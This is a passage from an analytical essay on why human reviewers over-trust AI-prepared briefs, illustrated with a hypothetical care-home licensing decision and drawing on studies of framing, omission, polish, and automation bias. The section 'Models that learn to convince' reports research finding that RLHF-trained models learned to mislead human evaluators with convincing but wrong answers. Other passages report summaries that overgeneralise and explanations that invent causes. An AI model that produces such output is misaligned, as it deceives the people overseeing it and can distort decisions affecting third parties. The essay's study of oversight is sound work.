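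The final experiment tested a remedy. Before making their estimate, half of 149 Stanford students answered an extra question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The difference between one-sided groups was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students rated the unseen arguments as nearly equal in strength to the ones they had read. It is therefore more likely that they hardly thought about the other side unless asked than that they thought it had a poor case.

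Applying these findings to the officer is an extrapolation, because no AI was involved and the students predicted other people's votes without deciding anything themselves. The students also knew they had heard only one side, whereas the officer may assume the brief is balanced and would then have even less reason to adjust for what it leaves out.

The missing material also differed. Brenner and colleagues deliberately put no new facts into either side's arguments, so a careful reader could have guessed most of the arguments from the background. An officer who asked how the home's manager would reply might similarly guess "we gave the doses and forgot to sign", which would give the officer a reason to search the file. But the officer could not guess that a nurse had already counted the stock and found evidence for that explanation.

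### The same facts in other words

The best-known framing experiment held the facts constant and changed only the description. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. A second group of 155 faced the same choice described in deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group preferred the certain option.

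Some psychologists object that the two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, part of the shift in choices reflects a sensible reading of an incomplete statement. Briefs are full of incomplete statements too, so their wording could still shift a reviewer's decision in the same way.

The experiment also casts doubt on an obvious remedy for the care-home brief, which is to print the total of 900 doses next to the 37 gaps so that the officer can work out the favourable figure. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were given the total of 600 and could have converted one description into the other by subtraction, but evidently many did not. But they were answering a hypothetical question, with no file to consult and no duty to anyone, and an official might take more trouble.

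In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims that were broader than the original, as when a result about the patients in one trial becomes a statement about patients in general. This is a form of qualification attrition, because it removes a study's limits, which are among its most important qualifications.

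Most of the models overgeneralised even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in a model's summary as in one written by a person. The models are now old, so these rates may no longer hold, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones.

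Peters and Chin-Yee studied texts and did not test whether reading them changed anyone's decisions. Alessa, Somane and colleagues studied both texts and readers in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They found that the models' summaries changed the sentiment of the source in roughly a quarter of cases, and that people were more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This is direct evidence that an AI summary can change a choice. But shoppers have no duty to check a review and lose little if they are wrong, so the size of the effect among officials is unknown.

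### Who writes the list of options

Controlling which options a reviewer sees is harder to study than wording, because an experimenter would have to know which options the person might otherwise have thought of. In the philosophical literature, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* helps describe what goes wrong by distinguishing opting from selecting an option. Opting means facing a weighty and often irreversible choice as one's own, which includes understanding what it rules out and being able to contest the terms on which it is presented, while selecting requires only picking from the options given.

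According to the paper, a system exercises much of its power before it lists any options. Representing need as a predicted cost, or merit as a score, already influences which courses of action look realistic. The illusion of choice can therefore arise even when there are plenty of options. The care-home brief could offer closure and six different sets of conditions, which would seem to give the officer a generous choice, but all seven options would presuppose that residents had missed their medicines.

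The concept needs some adjustment to fit this case. The paper offers no data and deals with people's decisions about their own lives, such as choosing a career. The officer is deciding about thirty residents, for whom a move may well be irreversible. If the officer relies too readily on the list, it narrows the options for residents who had no part in writing it and never see it.

In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 769 task records from 56 participants in the development of the AI model of the same name. For some of these tasks, the participants recorded who had proposed an option and who had made the final choice.

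| Decisions about methods and parameters | Share |
|---|---|
| AI proposed and a person selected | 55.4% |
| AI made the final choice | 9.2% |
| A person made the final choice, whoever proposed it | 85.5% |

Altogether the AI proposed 64.6 per cent of these methods and parameters. This division of labour is close to the one in the care-home case, where the system writes the list and a person picks from it. For decisions about the goals or scope of a task, the AI proposed and a person selected in only 16.9 per cent of cases, and people made the final choice in 93.4 per cent.

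The figures come from the model's developers, who studied their own project and relied on participants' reports, so the figures may make both the model and the people supervising it look better than they were. The figures also cannot show whether the selections were effective reviews, because we cannot tell from a recorded selection how many alternatives the person saw or whether they would have rejected a bad one.

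Other figures from the project suggest that people did more than approve the AI's work. Of 627 main outputs with a known outcome, 56.5 per cent were substantively revised, and in about three-quarters of those cases the AI made the revision after a person had commented. *Atria Dawn* also reports that most of the AI's proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already fixed. The researchers framed the problem and the AI filled in the options, whereas the care-home officer is in a weaker position because the system does both.

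Even these researchers warn that people might end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'". The median number of actions an AI agent took for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, so each human choice rested on more work than one person could inspect closely. The warning is a forecast by people with close experience of the work, and their own data do not yet support it.

### The objection that human staff have always done this

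Ministers, judges and generals have long depended on people who read the file for them. Under the US Army's doctrine of "completed staff work", which circulated from the 1940s, a staff officer should study a problem, settle the details with other staff, and present a finished solution that the commander only has to approve or disapprove. If this is sound practice, why should a three-page brief become suspect when an AI system writes it?

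In *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, Broniatowski (2019) makes a respectable case for compression in general. He argues that people decide mainly on the gist of information, or its essential point, and may misinterpret details given without it. He advises intelligence analysts to state the gist explicitly and tie any details to it. Where experts disagree, he advises looking for an overarching gist that integrates their views. Whether this preserves dissent depends on how analysts apply it. The summary "the charts are incomplete, and the experts disagree about why" fairly represents both the inspectors and the nurse, but "the home manages medicines poorly" leaves out what the nurse found.

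Human experts also leave out uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes experts who avoid stating how unsure they are because they feel that a figure would convey more precision than they have. Decision makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. Staff may also shape a brief to suit a superior's known wishes. An AI system has no promotion to gain by doing this, and it can attach a page reference to every claim with little effort. It would therefore be unfair to compare AI with an ideal human assistant. Hill likewise says that research on qualification attrition should compare AI with ordinary organisational summaries.

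So the dependence of the decider on the preparer is old, and so is the loss of caveats. Several other things do change.

Under the doctrine of completed staff work, a staff officer should be willing to sign the paper in the commander's place and stake their professional reputation on it. The commander can approve quickly partly because somebody with something to lose has already decided. An AI brief can look just as finished without anyone having made that commitment. In the care-home case, the reviewing officer may be the first person to take responsibility for any judgement in the brief, even though its form suggests that others already have.

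AI also changes how many briefs a council can prepare. A council that needed two days of staff time for each brief would prepare few of them and would probably assign the hardest cases to its best people. When briefs take almost no staff time, the council can have one for every decision, and occasional dependence on them becomes routine. The time saved could also help the officer test the first brief by ordering a second that argues for keeping the home open. But Hill warns that disagreement generated this way may still rest on the original model and sources. If the search missed the records under the previous owner's name, both briefs will lack them.

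When one system prepares many briefs, a fault like the one in that search affects all of them. Suppose the council licenses 200 care homes and 30 of them have changed hands. A system that searches only current names will miss the earlier records of all 30. A dozen human assistants would perhaps make more mistakes, but they would make different ones, and somebody would probably remember that a home used to have another name. Officers who compared their briefs might then notice that some went back further than others. With one system, every brief has the same gap, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. A single system is easier to correct once someone finds the fault, because the council can fix it once and run all 30 searches again, which it could hardly do with the habits of a dozen people.

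The last difference arises when the officer has a doubt. A human assistant who read the nurse's report and decided to leave it out knows what was left out. The officer can ask what the assistant was unsure about, and the assistant may mention the nurse unprompted. The officer can question the AI system too, and asking directly for any evidence that staff gave the doses might well bring up page 312. But to ask that, the officer must already suspect that the doses were given.

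## Completeness and polish: why reviewers stop looking

An officer who suspects that staff gave the doses can find the nurse's report within minutes. The argument's second premise is that a finished brief raises no such suspicion, because reviewers do not notice what is missing and stop searching once a file looks finished.

A brief looks complete if it seems to cover everything relevant. If the care-home brief has headings for medicines, staffing, the building and complaints, an officer reading it may be unable to think of a fifth. A brief looks polished if it reads as careful work, with clear sentences, consistent figures and a page reference after each claim. Completeness and polish need separate tests because a brief can have either without the other. Apparent completeness affects what the officer thinks lies outside the brief, while polish affects how much care the officer thinks went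 into it.

### The car that would not start

The classic test of apparent completeness used fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew trees with four to eight branches for the event "a car fails to start". One had seven: a flat battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the main branches.

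Cars break down for the same reasons whichever tree a mechanic sees, so the second group should have put every case that the first group placed under the pruned branches under "all other problems". But that branch grew only about half as much as it should have. If the pruned branches accounted for 40 cars in 100, for example, the mechanics would have put about 20 of them under "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the branches they could still see. College students, who took the same kind of test, noticed even less of what was missing.

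The mechanics surely knew about the pruned causes, since they repaired such cars for a living. The tree also gave them a labelled place for anything it left out, which most briefs do not. The officer seems worse off than the mechanics in both respects.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the level of detail, which made little difference. Splitting a single branch in two made the problem it described seem more important. A brief that put "late doses" and "unrecorded doses" under separate headings might likewise make one problem with medicines look like two.

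People may overlook a branch pruned from a fault tree for several reasons. They may judge by what comes to mind, and a missing branch doesn't remind them of its causes. They may file those causes under a remaining branch, such as a dead starter motor under "battery". Or they may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything common. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that judging by what comes to mind is a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories sometimes add to it.

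The right remedy depends on why officers overlook omissions. If they do so only because they trust the source, telling them to trust it less would be enough. But if the missing causes do not come to mind, a warning makes officers uneasy without telling them what to look for. The students who read one-sided legal arguments fit the second explanation. They made little use of a general reminder but much more use of a specific question about the other side.

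The participants had no decision to make and no file to open, and no AI drew the trees. The experiments are good evidence that people underestimate how much a tidy list omits, but this leads to a bad decision only if it also makes someone stop looking too early.

### When it makes sense to stop

Nobody can search for ever, so stopping is often right. A simple rule is to search further if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

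where *p* is the chance that the brief omits something decisive, *d* is the chance that the search would find it, *L* is the loss that finding it would avoid, and *c* is the cost of looking, in the same units as *L*. Dividing both sides by *dL* gives a threshold: the search is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *c*/(*dL*).

If *d* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 2/50, or 4 per cent. An officer who believes that the chance of a decisive omission is 3 per cent expects a search to be worth 1.5, which is less than *c*, and stops. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the search was worth 5 and the officer has missed a net gain of 3. This officer was neither lazy nor careless, but followed a sensible rule and erred only in estimating *p*, the quantity that the mechanics got wrong. If officers noticed only half of the risk, they would stop too early whenever the true chance was between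 4 and 8 per cent.

The rule also covers what to do after a search finds nothing. Such a search lowers the chance that an omission remains from *p* to *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). The figures below start from a true chance of 10 per cent.

| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a decisive omission | Value of another search | Worth the cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.0 | Yes |
| One | 5.3% | 2.6 | Yes |
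| Two | 2.7% | 1.4 | No |

The officer should search twice and then sign. This assumes that the second search is as likely to succeed as the first, so it has to use a different method, such as calling the inspector after a keyword search. Repeating the same keywords would have a *d* close to zero.

With a parking permit, where *L* might be 10, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and the officer can nearly always stop at the brief. These values are invented, and a real officer would have to guess them. The rule is still useful because it separates four reasons for stopping that look the same to an observer. An officer may think an omission unlikely, think a search would not find it, have little to lose personally, or find that looking takes too much effort.

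Some people stop looking because they would rather not know. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School ran an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that they often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. Besides taking time, reading the explanation might have complicated a profitable decision or troubled their conscience. Neither completeness nor polish explains this avoidance, so changing how the brief looks would not change these reviewers' behavior.

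People may also need less evidence before they feel they know enough. Valerio Capraro, a psychologist at the University of Milan-Bicocca, and colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, participants working alone declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the experiments, people working alone answered 27.5 per cent of questions correctly, and those with access to the AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly.

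Because of the choice of questions, the fall in accuracy is no guide to ordinary AI use, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The more interesting result for an officer is that so few people still said they did not know. Capraro and colleagues suggest that AI advice may lower the confidence people require before they commit, although their experiments do not establish this. An officer affected in this way would stop early even with a correct estimate of *p*.

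### What polish used to prove

Polish was once a fairly good sign of care. Someone who had written a clear summary of 400 pages, with consistent figures, had probably read most of those pages. A language model can write an equally polished summary whether it has selected the evidence well or badly.

Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause once someone has seen its effect, shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all files are the product of careful work, that 80 per cent of careful files are polished, and that 20 per cent of careless ones are. The chance that a polished file is careful is then

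(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose AI raises the share of polished files to 95 per cent among the careful ones and 90 per cent among the careless ones.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful files that are polished | 80% | 95% |
| Careless files that are polished | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that a polished file is careful | 80% | 51% |

Polish used to be four times as common among careful files as among careless ones, but it is now barely more common. The chance that a file was careful was already 50 per cent before the officer looked at it, so the officer now learns almost nothing from seeing that it is polished.

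The change can make a sound habit lead officers to miss decisive omissions. Suppose that careful files omit something decisive 1 per cent of the time and careless files 11 per cent of the time. Before AI, a polished file had a 3 per cent chance of a decisive omission, below the 4 per cent threshold, so an experienced officer was right to stop there. With AI, the chance is 5.9 per cent. An officer who keeps the old habit now stops too early, although the files look as good as ever.

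AI may also increase the share of files that are prepared carefully, since it can read all 400 pages when a tired assistant would skim them. If 80 per cent of files were careful, a polished one would have an 81 per cent chance of being careful, and the officer could trust it about as much as before. But polish would add only one percentage point to that chance, so the officer would need to know the system's record, which the file doesn't show.

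In an early test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, researchers gave nearly 800 management consultants a set of business tasks, some with the model and some without. Big Think's *Why great AI produces lazy humans* reports that on 18 ordinary tasks, graders found the AI-assisted work better written and more analytical. On a further task, which the consultants' firm had designed so that the model would fail, 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, against 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. The graders' praise for the writing concerned the ordinary tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the wrong answers were also well written, though they probably were, since the consultants used the same model.

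Researchers who tested 1,372 people found that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). The researchers suggest that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so scrutinise it less. In the first experiment, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants solved seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some might have given a wrong answer without any help, so the acceptance rate probably overstates how many the AI misled. The acceptance rate alone also can't separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of being given an answer.

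### Models that learn to convince

A model's training can make its errors harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what the judges approve. The aim is good answers, but the training rewards whatever the judges approve, which can include answers that are convincing but wrong.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering questions or writing programs. Nobody had asked the models to deceive. The training favoured persuasion because it was an easier way to win approval than getting more answers right.

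Wen and colleagues then tried rewarding correctness alone. A model earned the reward only if its answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training had not improved the explanations, which were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. A reviewer who judges a brief by how convincing it is will therefore approve some bad work and also doubt some good work, which raises the false override rate.

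These models are far behind today's, and developers' methods have changed since, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is now. But models still produce explanations that go beyond their evidence. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) audits 14,922 explanations that three models generated from data about people's activity, sleep and mood. In one example, the model had information about low activity, sleep and a drop in mood, and it suggested causes in the person's life that nothing in the data supported, using cautious language that seemed to keep to the evidence. The example was picked to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault is, but it does show that hedged wording can be part of the polish. In the care-home brief, "the gaps may reflect a culture of neglect" sounds restrained even though blank chart entries are not evidence of a culture.

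### Recommendations with and without reasons

The best field test of how an AI's written reasons affect reviewers comes from MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 people to screen 48 real applications to its 2024 health competition. GPT-4 had already recommended passing 20 of them and failing 28. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the bare recommendations, or with the recommendations plus a written rationale for each criterion. All screeners could read every application in full, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes per application.

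Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the written reasons made evaluators more inclined to defer to the AI. The paper's figures support a narrower claim, because the table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. For screeners without AI, that share is how often they happened to agree with a recommendation they never saw.

| AI recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
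|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Overall, the bare recommendation raised agreement by 19 points, and adding reasons raised it by only two more. The reasons made a clear difference only when the AI recommended failing an application on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was worth an outside reviewer's time. They made no reliable difference on objective criteria, such as whether the venture had a working prototype.

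A likely explanation is that a screener can check a claim about a prototype against the application but has nothing comparable to check when the AI calls an application weak, so a fluent argument has more influence. If so, the care-home officer should be warier of "the home is poorly managed" than of "37 missed doses". The second claim is plainly wrong, but the officer could find that out by spending a few minutes with the charts.

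Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates and 156 were students or recent graduates, though Wright describes them all as experienced. The distinction mattered little, because expertise made no reliable difference to how far the reasons swayed people on subjective rejections.

More agreement with the AI would be welcome if the AI were right. A conference version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that AI recommendations improved decisions with or without reasons, but that adding reasons brought no further gain. In the latest version, as Wright quotes it, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators followed more of the AI's mistaken rejections. The versions disagree about whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI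 at all, but both find that adding reasons made people more compliant and no more accurate. The standard of accuracy was an expert panel's opinion, which can also be wrong about a young venture.

In the latest version of their paper, Lane and colleagues say that persuasive text took the place of screeners' independent checking. The 2025 working paper offers only indirect evidence for this. They counted mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners examined an application. When the AI gave reasons for failing an application on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around to find support for their view. The timer also kept decision times similar in all conditions, so the experiment could not show whether the AI's reasons would lead people with no time limit to finish sooner.

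### When reasons help a reviewer find errors

Reasons are still worth giving. A bare recommendation to withdraw the licence gives the officer nothing to check, but if it cites "37 missed doses" with a page reference, the officer can find the error. The gains in the default judgment reviews, where the assistant cited the case file, are consistent with this.

The stopping rule makes the disagreement more precise. Reasons help when they reduce the effort of looking for errors or make errors easier to find. They do harm when they make the reviewer think errors are unlikely without making them any rarer. If a page reference cuts the effort of checking a claim from 2 to 0.1, the threshold for checking falls from 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and even a confident officer should check. A persuasive paragraph with nothing to check does not change the threshold and lowers only the officer's estimate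 of the risk.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis that draws similar conditions from research on over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when working through them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. A brief with 60 page references might not meet the first condition, because checking them all could take as long as reading the relevant parts of the file. The second was not met for Chan's loan officers, whose bonuses gave them a reason to leave the explanation closed.

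A page reference also helps only if the officer opens it, and an officer may take the number of references as proof enough. Five references for the missed doses could all lead to pages that repeat the same 37 gaps, and it would then be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations. The officer would not notice that mistake by counting the references or by checking that each one is accurate.

Even a reviewer who checks everything needs the stated reasons to be the ones that drove the recommendation. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) proposes testing this by having a model name the three factors that most influenced its output, then altering the inputs to see whether those factors were necessary or sufficient for that output. A council could run a simple version by changing the number of gaps from 37 to three and asking for the recommendation again. If the system still recommended closure,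 the gaps were not necessary to its answer, and the officer who spent an hour checking them was checking a reason the recommendation did not depend on.

Lane and colleagues make a related point about GPT-4's rationales, which came from the same text-generating process as its recommendations and did not record how the model had worked. Such a rationale can still be useful, because an officer can judge the evidence for closure without knowing how the system reached its recommendation. But even if the officer finds the stated reasons sound, the system may not have weighed everything else properly.

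The last condition is that the error must show in the reasons. Misreading the charts meets this condition because the brief makes a claim that the inspectors' report contradicts, but leaving out the nurse's report does not.

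## Automation bias: how a proposed answer steers the reviewer

The officer could correct "37 missed doses" by reading the inspectors' report, but may see no need to when a recommendation is already on the screen. The argument's third premise is that a proposed answer replaces the reviewer's own reasoning. If so, an officer who reads "withdraw the licence" starts by judging that answer and may never work out their own.

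### From a proposed answer to an approval

Psychologists explain this replacement as a sequence. The first answer acts as an anchor, the reviewer looks for reasons to accept it, and once they have found some, they never work out the alternatives.

Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65 (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

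People may start from the anchor and adjust too little. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposes a different mechanism, which is closer to what a reviewer does. When people consider whether an answer might be right, they recall facts that would support it, and those facts then influence their own estimate. An officer who asks whether the home deserves to lose its licence will think of the families' complaints and the gaps in the charts, because these support closing it.

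Many of these facts fit other answers equally well. Chart entries would be blank whether staff missed the doses or gave them and forgot to sign. The officer's reasons for closure can therefore be accurate and relevant without favouring closure over the other answers.

Working backward from an answer is sometimes an efficient way to check it. Most people find it easier to confirm a crossword answer than to think of one, and a wrong answer soon clashes with the letters around it. The method fails when a wrong recommendation would fit everything the reviewer looks at.

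*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) contrasts this backward reasoning with reasoning forward from the evidence. In the study, 32 professional pilots did a realistic task in which they chose where to divert a flight. The study compared a system that recommends an airport with one that helps pilots assess their surroundings throughout the flight. The continuous help encouraged pilots to think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had both this help and recommendations. However, the recommendations could interrupt their forward reasoning. In the care-home case, an officer reasoning forward would ask what the blank entries mean before asking what to do about the home.

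A common measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first thinks that residents missed 10 doses, reads 37 in the brief and settles on 28, the officer has moved 18 of the 27 doses towards the brief's figure, a weight of about 0.67. A recommendation from a system with a good record is evidence, unlike a number from a wheel, so moving towards it can be sensible and a high weight is not in itself a sign of bias. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to include wrong advice, preferably with errors that participants could have discovered.

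### Thirty pilots and a poor route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports the experiment that best shows what happens between a proposed answer and its approval. The researchers asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked at a computer with a weather map on one screen and figures for fuel, time and turbulence on another.

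Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the planning tool. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from point to point and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all these tools and also suggested a route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original one. These pilots were told they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

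Every pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as well as their choices. In the third case, which was set up to mislead the pilots, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. With its strictest limits, which the automatic version used by default, it proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and close to where forecasters expected another. Such storms can grow quickly in Texas, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer. Pilots could draw it in every version or, with the search function, find it by allowing light turbulence and rain.

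| Out of 10 pilots in each version | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: chose the computer's route or drew the same one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First case: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Third case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third case: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave the main result as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan, which was four pilots compared with one. If the tool made no difference and the same five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route anyway, at least four of the five would be in the automatic group by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Layton and colleagues gave no significance test for this comparison.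 They also wrote that the design could induce 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan, which is too strong, because one pilot in ten chose that plan without any suggestion.

The think-aloud records show that nine of the ten pilots in the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group, so they did not accept the suggestion blindly. Several of them drew the western route, saw that forecasters expected moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They noticed no other plausible route, so they fell back on the eastern one without examining the storms on either side of it as closely.

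Two pilots show how much it can matter whether a reviewer treats an objection to an alternative as a reason to drop it or as a problem to solve. One pilot, in the automatic version, compared the suggested route with the original before he had looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, found turbulence and took the suggested eastern route, though he said in the interview afterwards that he would have preferred the western one. The other pilot, in the on-request version, glanced at the weather, asked the computer for a route and got the same eastern suggestion. He also sketched a western route and found turbulence near its end, but he raised the altitude there to avoid it and chose that route.

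Based on these records, the third premise seems to need amending. A reviewer may generate alternatives and still judge them more strictly than the answer already proposed. The care-home officer might think of a pharmacist's audit, object that it takes two weeks, and go back to closing the home without asking how long it would take to find beds for thirty people.

In the first case, the pilots did fail to generate alternatives. All the pilots flew north of a storm, but most of those who drew their own routes left more room. Drawing a route one leg at a time required them to enlarge the map where the flight could turn towards its destination. They then saw how close the shorter path ran to the storm, and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 other pilots looked at the computer's route on the national map, thought it looked fine and took it. Both routes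 were reasonable, but the pilots who drew their own had considered a risk that most of the others had not. Layton and colleagues conclude that calling such behaviour "overreliance" explains little, because it leaves out what the pilots saw and when.

Reviewers who do all the work themselves avoid some of the system's errors but make some of their own. In the second case, a northern route had a tailwind and a southern one a headwind. All ten pilots in the automatic version and nine in the on-request version went north. Four of the ten who sketched went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route had picked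 each leg to avoid the nearest storm, without comparing whole routes.

The fourth case had no clearly right answer, because the quicker route lay in the direction the storm was moving. Seven pilots in the automatic version took the computer's choice, compared with five in each of the other versions. This difference is too small to show an effect.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for Enroute Flight Planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reviewed both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in someone's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions, and that a poor recommendation can push them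 strongly towards a poor decision. The dispatchers' results are more relevant to the care-home officer because dispatchers do this work at a desk as part of their job. But the effect of showing a suggestion early is harder to isolate than the effect of showing one at all. In the pilots' third case, only one more pilot chose the eastern route with the automatic version than with the version in which pilots had to ask.

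### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

The flight planners had to weigh uncertain forecasts, so some of their poor choices were defensible. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues ran experiments in which participants could find the right answer on other instruments. They counted omission errors, where people missed a problem, separately from commission errors, where people followed wrong advice.

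In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce events, students who had it missed 41 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

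The omission figures have the better comparison, because the students without an aid show how easy the events were to notice. Almost all of them noticed the events, but many students missed them when a machine was also monitoring. The 65 per cent is harder to interpret on its own, although the students had been trained to trust the gauges, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Professional pilots also made such errors. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and staged automation failures, such as an instruction to change altitude that the system did not load correctly. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. The experimenters also displayed a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments remained normal, and every pilot who faced it shut the engine down. A pilot might reasonably act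 even on a warning that is probably false, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft.

About two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An officer asked to record why they approved the brief might similarly remember seeing support for it in the file that was not there. If so, even an honest written justification is weak evidence that the officer examined anything.

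A further experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), found that pairs made omission and commission errors as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

That contrast matters for the care-home brief. A trained officer might question "37 missed doses" because the claim is on the page, but the same training may not help them notice that the nurse's report is missing. The contrast was found in aviation simulators. A plausible explanation is that a warning about bad advice gives people something to check only when there is advice, and that would apply outside aviation too.

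### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine provides most of the evidence on newer systems. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven were about healthcare. They most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with wrong AI recommendations.

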